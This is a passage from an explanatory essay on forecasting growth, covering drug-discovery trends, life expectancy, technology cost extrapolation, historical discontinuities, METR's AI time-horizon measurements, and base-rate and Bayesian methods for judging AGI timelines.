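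Trials can sometimes go much faster. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 reached the public within a year of the virus's genome becoming available in January 2020. Infections were common and the vaccines worked very well, so the results came quickly. In the main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. A drug meant to slow Alzheimer's can't produce such a clear result in a few months. Deloitte also credits flexible regulators and unprecedented investment for the speed, and says the urgency faded as the emergency passed.

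The vaccines also show why averages can mislead. Scannell notes that a few products provide most of the benefit, while most new drugs add little. A count of approvals would give the vaccines that helped end a pandemic the same weight as a drug that is slightly better than existing ones.

Choosing better targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on, could achieve more than faster discovery. About 10% of drugs that enter trials win approval. The Century of Biology reports that drugs are two to three times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence supports their mechanism. If the success rate rose to 25%, each approval would require four drugs to enter trials instead of ten.

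Something like this may have helped end Eroom's law. Scannell attributes the improvement after 2010 partly to genetics, which let companies match treatments to patients with rare diseases that have a simple genetic cause. Genetics has helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes usually matter less. The past record is therefore good evidence that trials will slow any new drug, but weak evidence about a future method of choosing targets for common diseases. It mostly shows what happens when companies test more candidates without knowing which will work.

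### Is life expectancy slowing?

People often cite longer lifespans as a success that is not reflected in drug statistics. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about 2.4 years per decade since 1840, from 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. Experts had repeatedly announced a maximum, and the record passed each one, on average within five years of publication. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at 64.75 years, unaware that women in New Zealand had already exceeded it.

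Bloom and colleagues treat it as normal for life expectancy to grow by a fixed number of years per decade, unlike income, which grows by a percentage. They found that American life expectancy had risen by 1.8 years per decade since 1950 with no sign of slowing. It then stopped rising, and was about 78.9 years in 2014 and 78.8 in 2019.

Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, found that the slowdown extended well beyond the United States. Gains in life expectancy slowed overall from 1990 to 2019 across eight countries with the longest-lived populations, Hong Kong and the United States. They considered it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100. Preventing a child's death can add eighty years of life, while preventing a death at 85 usually adds only a few, so as early deaths become rare,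 raising the average further requires much larger improvements among the old.

Supporters of continued progress can reply that the same objection would have seemed convincing in 1950. By then, rich countries had prevented many deaths among the young, but Oeppen and Vaupel showed that gains after the age of 65 then kept record life expectancy rising. The American slowdown is also partly due to drug overdoses, which aren't evidence of a biological limit. But the record has been rising more slowly. Life expectancy for Japanese women rose from 84.6 years in 2000 to 87.5 in 2019, or about 1.5 years per decade.

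Olshansky and colleagues make an important exception to their forecast for treatments that slow ageing itself. Neither study can show whether such treatments will arrive, because no past gain in life expectancy came from one.

### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts this kind of break in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects that AI more capable than the best scientists could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years begin when such AI exists, so the forecast can't have failed yet. He argues that most progress comes from a small number of broad advances, such as gene editing and cheap sequencing, and that more talented researchers could make them much more often.

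Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, which is one reason he expects a tenfold rather than a hundredfold acceleration. He thinks trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and cites the COVID-19 vaccines as evidence that better treatments can get through trials faster. This is reasonable for treatments with large, rapid effects, but less convincing for drugs that prevent dementia or slow ageing, because the benefits of even a perfect one might take years to appear.

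Amodei's forecast for lifespans has a weaker basis. He suggests life expectancy might double to 150, which he regards as in line with the twentieth century, when it rose from about 40 to 75. But much of that increase came from preventing early deaths, which can't be repeated on the same scale. At the rate Oeppen and Vaupel found, 2.4 years per decade, life expectancy would rise by 24 years in a century, to about 111 for Japanese women. Reaching 150 would require something new, such as control over ageing, not just the usual progress at ten times the speed.

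Scannell thinks AI is useful but calls the most optimistic forecasts "just preposterous". He thinks solving the technical problems would not be enough, because drug development depends on regulation, markets and medical practice as well as science. He compares AI to electric motors before factories had reorganised around them. He also warns that training AI on data from poor laboratory models only produces wrong answers faster. Deloitte says that in every edition of its report it named a technology that might solve the industry's problems, and each took longer than optimists expected.

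These criticisms apply mainly to AI that speeds up existing methods. Scannell is more hopeful about companies that start with data from human patients and use AI to learn more from it, since this could improve the choice of drugs as well as the number tested.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Early results show more progress in making molecules than in choosing targets. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of these drugs passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, close to the industry average. Few drugs had reached Phase II, so that figure could change considerably.

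The most informative case so far is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. These two groups had fewer than 20 patients each, so the result needs a larger trial to confirm it.

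Other results from 2025 were mixed. Recursion, another early AI drug company, dropped its drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels after longer treatment failed to confirm early signs of benefit. In December, Takeda reported success in Phase III with zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with the help of computers. Biologists already knew the drug's target, however, so the result is better evidence that computers can help design molecules than that they can help find new ways to treat disease.

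Companies disagree about whether an "AI drug" has been approved, because AI tools now help develop many conventional drugs. The Century of Biology finds the argument unproductive. A better test of the optimists' case would be whether drugs with AI-chosen targets pass Phase II trials more often than other drugs, especially for common diseases.

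## When technology trends continue and when they break

Forecasts for whole economies are hard to score because a century provides only ten separate decades to check them against. Individual technologies provide many more cases, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, tested how well a simple extrapolation would have predicted the costs of 53 technologies.

### Scoring past forecasts

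Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they calculated each technology's average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and projected it forward. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which extended up to 20 years ahead, with actual costs.

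Their model is a random walk with drift:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Shocks have lasting effects in the model. If a shortage pushes the price up this year, the forecast price falls at the usual rate from that higher level, rather than returning to the old trend line.

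Forecast errors therefore grow with time. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster estimates the drift from m years of data, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is about

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate over the forecast period, and the τ²/m term comes from misestimating the drift, an error that repeats every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the past data (τ = m). For longer forecasts, misjudging the trend adds more error than future shocks do.

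Actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this and used it to forecast the price of solar panels. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after 33 years in which the price fell by about 10% a year, with typical shocks of 0.15 on the log scale. The forecast for 2030 works as follows:

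1. Over 17 years, the expected change in the log price is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7. The median forecast is 0.82 × e^−1.7, or $0.15.
2. The formula gives 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8, so the typical error is 0.15 × √25.8 = 0.76.
3. The correction for runs of good and bad years raises this to 1.03.
4. A 95% range extends 1.96 typical errors either side of the median, from about $0.02 to $1.13.

The same method gives these forecasts, in 2013 dollars per watt:

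| Year | Median | 95% range | Chance of a higher price than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20–1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 | 5% |

The range of forecast prices gets much wider further into the future, but the prediction that the price will fall becomes more likely to be right. A long trend is therefore better evidence of direction than of the exact level.

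The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved over the whole record, including the years they were forecasting. The 13 they dropped include nuclear power, whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their data. Of the 53 they kept, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, the year before the first oil shock. Their test shows that progress usually continues in technologies that turn out to keep improving, but it is less informative about how often a promising technology stalls.

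Fast-improving technologies were also harder to predict. For DNA sequencing, the typical yearly shock was about as large as the average yearly improvement. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few of the records are long enough to test this.

Some forecasters prefer Wright's law to extrapolating costs over time. Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its total output to date doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors are mostly in the same direction and similar in size. Accounting for total output therefore does little to reduce forecast errors when the trend changes.

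### Solar power and three trends that stopped

The International Energy Agency expected the growth of solar power to slow sharply. In a scenario meant to be favourable to renewable energy, it assumed that solar panels would supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. Farmer and Lafond instead extended solar's past growth and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar has since grown much faster than the agency's scenario required, but it still supplies far less than a fifth of the world's energy, so the extrapolation was also badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond had warned that output strays from an exponential path more than cost does.

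Experts made the opposite mistake with nuclear power. For several decades, their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Nuclear and solar power both came into use in the late 1950s. Nuclear electricity then became two to three times as expensive, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecasting consultant Theodore Modis (2012) notes that nuclear power's share of the world's energy grew unusually fast in the 1970s and then more slowly. He attributes the slowdown to public opposition, which he thinks the rapid growth provoked.

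Processor clock speeds, which measure how many steps a chip can take each second, rose from a few megahertz in the late 1970s to more than 3 gigahertz in the early 2000s. They have risen little since, because faster chips produced too much heat. Chipmakers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on one chip. Extrapolating the number of transistors would therefore have produced a good forecast, but extrapolating clock speed would not have.

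Aircraft speed records rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and by 129 a year from 1956 to 1976. If that pace had continued for another fifty years, the record would now be about 6,400 miles per hour higher. The 1976 record for jets still stands, and no airliner has matched Concorde since it stopped flying in 2003. Engineers could build faster aircraft, but few customers would pay for them.

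### How common are sudden jumps?

Progress can also speed up suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years. Only five years passed, so the jump is 95 years.

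In 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Many occurred in trends so irregular that a jump was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Only 14 jumps were both longer than a century and clearly outside the earlier trend. They came from ten events, which Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes one by one:

- the Pyramid of Djoser and the George Washington Bridge
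- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles
- a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure. The first telegraph cable counts as 2,085 years of progress in sending a short message across the Atlantic. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons represent about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

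A jump also differs from a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of growth. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. After the invention of the printing press, by contrast, the number of books produced began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. Trend breaks matter more for a growth forecast, and AI Impacts' count of jumps does not show how often they happen.

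The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships also grew hyperbolically for a time, following a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Like the formula for world population, the curve fitted well until shortly before that date. Compared with this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of its time, instead of about 400.

Some jumps were predictable. Planes got faster for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far without stopping. When one could, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Someone following the range and speed of planes could have predicted this jump, although there was no sign of it in the record for Atlantic crossings.

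Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one large, clear jump. This is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound. Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had made a big jump, and guessed that about 4 of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That suggests that 8% of technologies have such a jump at some point, and that for those that do, the chance of it happening in a given year is about 1%.

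Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study pointed out that it had examined eight of his technologies. Sempere had listed seven of these as plausible big jumps, and the study confirmed three of the eight. Large jumps are therefore probably uncommon, but not rare enough for a forecaster to ignore. The study found no large jump in chess programs' ratings from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition errors when the much-praised AlexNet system appeared in 2012, though for image recognition there were only two earlier years to compare.

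### Every exponential ends somewhere

Modis argues that a technological singularity can't happen because every exponential is the beginning of an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first, then more slowly as the grass runs out. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, growth depends both on the size already reached and on the room that remains:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the current level, M is the ceiling and α is the initial growth rate. When X is small relative to M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. By the time X reaches a fraction p of the ceiling, continued exponential growth from the start would have produced a level 1/(1 − p) times as high. That level is 11% above X at a tenth of the ceiling and 100% above X at half of it.

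The gap is therefore smallest when a forecast would be most useful. The table shows two S-curves that start at 1 and double every year at first, with ceilings of 1,000 and 100,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 15 | 970 | 24,700 |
| 20 | 999 | 91,300 |

After five years the curves differ by 3%, far less than a typical yearly shock to the price of solar panels. Five years of ordinary data could fit either curve equally well, although one ends up a hundred times as high as the other.

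Modis's own work shows the same problem with real data. He fitted an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and got a ceiling below 10 billion. He then fitted one to the past two thousand years and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, give or take 75%. He thinks several S-curves could follow one another, so both ceilings might be right, but a forecaster still needs to know which one comes next.

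He also tries to estimate how much growth is left. He argues that by the time a trend seriously affects society, it has reached about 7% to 13% of its ceiling, so it can grow at most about fourteenfold from there. However, these percentages come from curves whose ceilings he had already estimated. For the number of transistors on a chip, he built in the assumption that growth would end by the late 2020s.

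Two of Modis's forecasts proved too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors to rise less than eightfold before growth stopped. Thorstad reports a 33-million-fold increase from 1972 to 2022, which is one doubling every two years. Modis agrees that the number doubled at that pace up to 2012, so it must have risen about 32-fold in the following decade. He also predicted that internet use would peak at 72% of Americans, but around nine in ten now use it.

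Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off. Modis replies that the whole series follows a larger S-curve. This may well be true, since nothing physical can grow forever. His argument is a good reason to reject infinite growth, but it is little help in predicting the next twenty years because nobody knows where the larger curve will level off.

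### How fast is AI improving?

The best-known series for AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

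METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Part of the change came from remeasuring older models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate. If a 16-hour horizon doubled every seven months, after two years it would be about 170 hours, or one month of full-time work. If it doubled every 89 days, it would be about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of work. The series begins in 2019, so if it behaved like Farmer and Lafond's technologies, uncertainty about the rate would become the larger source of error in forecasts beyond about 2033.

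One reason to expect slower growth is that AI companies cannot keep raising the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning as quickly as they have been. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the companies' computing power.

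The measurements are also uncertain. METR (2026) found in March that the mix of tasks can often change a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the horizon by up to 35%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could make some of the earlier growth look too impressive, but it doesn't explain the rise from one hour to 12 in the year to February 2026.

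AI models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it tracks the results, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. It could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR could not have used those tasks to tell whether later models had stopped improving or had improved twice as fast.

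In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe the abilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but AI does worse when a task requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

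Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index compares models given different tests by estimating how hard each test is and how able each model is. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, 167. The best score rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to around April 2024, and the pace has been fairly steady since.

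AI progress may have sped up again at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent more than two months examining the company's internal data. On the index of test results that Anthropic uses, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

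The evidence for acceleration depends partly on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the released models alone could show a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models make that interpretation untenable. There is only about a year of data, so telling a single jump from a change in trend depends on a few data points.

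### From capability to output

AI time horizons and productivity figures measure different things. Between February and November 2025, the longest time horizon METR had measured rose more than fivefold, from 60 minutes to 320. American output per hour grew by 2.3% that year, down from 3.2% in 2024. It would therefore have been a mistake to infer from slow productivity growth that AI had stopped improving, or from AI's rapid improvement that productivity was about to soar.

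Even in research on AI itself, test results may be a poor guide to useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares forecasts based on METR's chart and the Epoch index with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam finds that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest if extended. He attributes the gap to real work being messy, whereas tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

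To get from AI's abilities to output, a forecaster has to assume how much people will use it and how much it will help them:

rise in output per hour ≈ share of working hours that use AI × productivity gain in those hours

Suppose two forecasters agree that the time horizon will reach a month of work within five years, and that people will be 30% more productive when they use AI. One expects people to use it in 10% of working hours, and the other in 50%. Output per hour rises by 3% in the first forecast and 15% in the second, or by about 0.6% and 2.8% a year. Which forecast is right depends on how reliable AI has to be before firms trust it, how quickly they reorganise, and whether the time saved can go into work that still limits production. Better measurements of the horizon would not settle these questions.

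The effect could also be sudden. A system that fails half the time needs constant supervision, so doubling the length of the tasks it attempts may save little labour. If it became reliable enough to work alone, firms could use it for many jobs at once, much as planes suddenly overtook ships on the Atlantic after years of steady improvement. The formula above would no longer apply, because it covers only AI that helps people during their working hours. Output would depend on how many AI workers companies could afford to run and how much work still needed people.

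## How to weigh continuation against a break

Trends in technology and economic growth usually continue but sometimes break. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, while one who takes the inside view reasons from how this particular case works. Here, the outside view relies on the 150 years of steady American growth and the inside view on the models of AI doing research, and they lead to very different forecasts.

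### Choosing the comparison

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped write a school textbook in Israel. His team expected to finish in about two years. One member, an expert on school curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he gave a short estimate like everyone else. The book took eight years. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the story in a 1993 paper, which argued that people plan from the details of their own project and neglect the base rate for similar projects.

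People forecasting the effects of AI lack the obvious set of comparison cases that Kahneman's colleague had. In 2008 Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this problem online. Hanson compared advanced AI with the transitions to farming and industry, which were growth modes in his earlier model. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve itself very quickly. He accepted that base rates work for something like homework, where the next assignment resembles the last, but thought self-improving AI was too unlike anything before it. Hanson distrusted arguments from mechanisms that nobody had tested against past cases.

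If AI belongs with electricity and computers, the base rate suggests growth of about 2% a year, but if it belongs with farming and steam power, growth could become many times faster. A forecaster can't use the outside view to find out which group AI belongs with, because choosing the past cases to compare it with already requires an opinion about that.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasters since the 1980s, found that the most accurate ones tend to start with a base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. When the right comparison is unclear, a forecaster can try several and see how much the answer changes, which for economic growth is a great deal.

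### Counting steady decades

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, also applies to breaks in a growth trend:

chance of a break in the next period = (breaks so far + 1) / (periods so far + 2)

The extra numbers act like two imaginary periods added to the record, one with a break and one without, so that a short record can't produce certainty. American income per person has grown steadily for about 15 decades, so the chance of a break in the next decade is 1/17, or 6%. With no breaks in n periods, the chance of at least one in the next m is m/(n + m + 1), which gives 11% for the next two decades and 30% for the next seven. Even on this record, a break before the end of the century would not be very surprising, although it could be a fall in growth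 as easily as a rise.

How much weight to give continuation or a break depends on which history the forecaster counts. The table applies the same rule to three records. The third uses Christiano's list of how long the world economy took to double each time.

| Record | Events counted | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 decades of American growth | No breaks | 1/17, or 6% per decade |
| About 1,000 decades since farming began | One break, the Industrial Revolution | 2/1,002, or 0.2% per decade |
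| Nine comparisons between one doubling of the world economy and the next | Six in which the later doubling was faster | 7/11, or 64% for the next doubling |

The 64% refers to a much milder event, because a doubling just one year faster would count. The rule also ignores order, so it gives the two most recent slowdowns no more weight than the accelerations of earlier centuries. None of these numbers is a good forecast by itself. Either "growth has been steady" or "growth has mostly accelerated" can serve as a base rate, and the resulting estimates differ more than 300-fold.

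### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule has a worse problem, which Davidson (2021) set out to fix in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He wanted a prior, a starting probability to adjust as evidence comes in, for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

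But the rule would also have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten, which is too high for a very ambitious project. The forecast also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose four inputs: when the attempts began, what counts as one trial, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower that chance. If the first trial had a chance of 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

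1 / (N + n/v)

The number v controls how quickly failures count against success, and Davidson usually sets it to 1. Laplace's rule is the case in which N = 2 and v = 1. With Davidson's central value of N = 300, the calculation is as follows:

1. In 1956 the chance of success in the first year was 1/300.
2. After 64 years of failure, it was 1/364.
3. Over the next 16 years, the chance of at least one success was 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%.

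Sixty-four years without AGI therefore hardly changed the yearly chance of developing it. A forecaster who gives a much lower chance must have expected, before anyone tried, that AGI would take many centuries.

To choose N, Davidson compares AGI with several groups of past projects and gives more weight to those that seem more relevant. In one made-up example, researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years of the first attempt, which implies N = 61. His actual comparisons include 11 ambitious goals that scientists eventually reached, which took a median of 75 years. He also considers how rarely a technology transforms work and society. He settles on a range of 100 to 1,000 for N but calls all his arguments for it fairly weak.

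The estimate also depends on how a trial is defined. AI research has grown quickly, so defining trials by research effort or computing power instead of years puts many more of them in the near future. The table shows the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of research | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A fixed percentage increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
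| A fixed percentage increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

After weighing these versions and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. He finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036.

The same method improves on Laplace's answer for economic growth. Someone who initially thought a break had a 1 in 10 chance in any decade would, after 15 steady decades, put the chance for the next decade at 1/(10 + 15), or 4%. Someone who started at 1 in 100 would put it at 1/115, or 0.9%. Seeing the same 15 decades only narrows the gap between their estimates from tenfold to a little over fourfold.

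In a comment on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a reader calls the framework "useless", arguing that a first trial with a sensible probability has no clear meaning. Davidson agrees that research is not a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. He also tried models in which AGI requires several steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of his framework's. The reader's complaint is strongest against any exact value of N, and Davidson partly concedes it by using a wide range.

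A reader of *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that the same prior should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as treatments that extend life faster than people age. Transformation could then come from any of several fields, so its total chance is higher than the chance for AI alone. These other technologies also provide a way to test the prior. If scientists seriously pursue fifty such goals and reach almost none, N = 300 is too optimistic.

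Davidson deliberately left out how close AI already is to AGI, the evidence many people care about most. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were so far from human abilities. AI has improved greatly since then, so by 2026 that reason for lowering the forecasts is much weaker. His figures also concern the arrival of AGI rather than its effect on the economy. His prior for AGI by 2100 was 20%, and he gave explosive growth a 30% chance if such AI arrives. Multiplying the two gives 6%, far below the even odds that Erdil and Besiroglu reached after examining the mechanisms.

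### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis makes extraordinary claims, meaning claims with a low prior probability, and that these need extraordinary evidence. Its supporters need to give many excellent reasons to believe it, beyond showing that runaway growth in machine intelligence is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it. Until they do, he thinks people should consider the hypothesis improbable.

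In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says he had a similar first reaction. He thinks that when a claim sounds too wild, a simple comparison usually makes it look very unlikely. Most new companies don't become the next Google, for example, so a founder who predicts this has a lot to prove. For AI, the comparison is with the world economy, which has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. If AI were about to change everything, growth should already be rising. Karnofsky calls this argument reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

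Karnofsky replies that steady growth looks normal only over the past two centuries. The world economy has grown more in that time than in all earlier history. Growth at today's rate would also reach physical limits within about 8,000 years, so it must change eventually. The argument about limits is weak evidence for a change soon, since 8,000 years is a long time and the change might be a fall in growth. The argument from history is stronger, but it relies on early data that Garfinkel and others doubt. Karnofsky uses the historical record to judge the burden of proof, not as his main forecast.

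A Bayes factor quantifies the burden of proof. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. The table uses Davidson's estimates for AGI as the prior and shows how strong the other evidence would have to be to reach Karnofsky's forecasts for AI that can automate scientific progress.

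| By | Prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

A medical test that detects 84% of cases and gives false alarms for 12% of healthy people has a Bayes factor of 7. Evidence about AI would need to be about as informative. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 instead needs a factor of about 1,000 to reach even odds. Thorstad and Karnofsky agree that improbable claims need strong evidence, but they start from different priors, partly because they are discussing different claims.

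Davidson's 8% prior for AGI at roughly human level can't serve as a prior for the runaway intelligence that Thorstad argues against, because such AGI doesn't imply runaway intelligence. Karnofsky accepts a prior of about 1 in 1,000 for his bolder claim that this may be the most important century, so he has a good deal to prove. A forecaster who expects growth of 10% a year doesn't have to defend either claim, but does have to explain why the economy would depart from 150 years of much slower growth.

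### What slow growth does to the odds

A forecaster who has a prior can update it using the productivity figures. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the prior chance of a transformation within 20 years is 20%, or odds of 20 to 80 (0.25). Suppose also that if a transformation were coming, there would be a 30% chance of early signs in the growth figures by now, and that otherwise there would be no chance of them. "Slow growth" here means growth within its usual postwar range, which includes the pickup since 2019.

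1. If a transformation is coming, the chance of seeing slow growth today is 70%.
2. If none is coming, the chance is 100%.
3. The Bayes factor is 0.7/1, so the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175.
4. Converting odds to a probability gives 0.175/1.175, or about 15%.

If early signs would appear before 90% of breaks, their absence has a Bayes factor of 0.1 and lowers the chance of a break to about 2%. The table gives more values.

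| Chance that early signs would already show | Chance of transformation after seeing slow growth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 90% | 2% |

Two people can therefore disagree about whether slow growth matters because they differ on how long a major technology will take to raise productivity. If firms need decades to reorganise, as they did with electricity, slow growth today is weak evidence about growth 20 years from now. If AI workers could replace people as soon as companies could run them, growth might also stay slow until shortly before the transformation. Slow growth is strong evidence against a transformation only if large effects should come early and build gradually.

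Slow growth is stronger evidence against an early transformation than a later one. Suppose the 20% consists of a 4% chance within five years and a 16% chance in the fifteen years after that. Suppose also that the earlier transformation would have a 90% chance of already showing in growth figures, and the later one a 20% chance. Slow growth then cuts the chance of the earlier one from 4% to 0.4%, and of the later one only from 16% to 14%. Karnofsky likewise treats stagnation as evidence mainly against very early dates.

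Growth can rise without a transformation coming, as it did in the 1990s, but the example assumes it can't. If ordinary booms would produce similar signs a quarter of the time, slow growth is weaker evidence against a transformation and leaves a 19% chance of one instead of 15%. For the same reason, a future boom would be weaker evidence for a transformation than the example implies.

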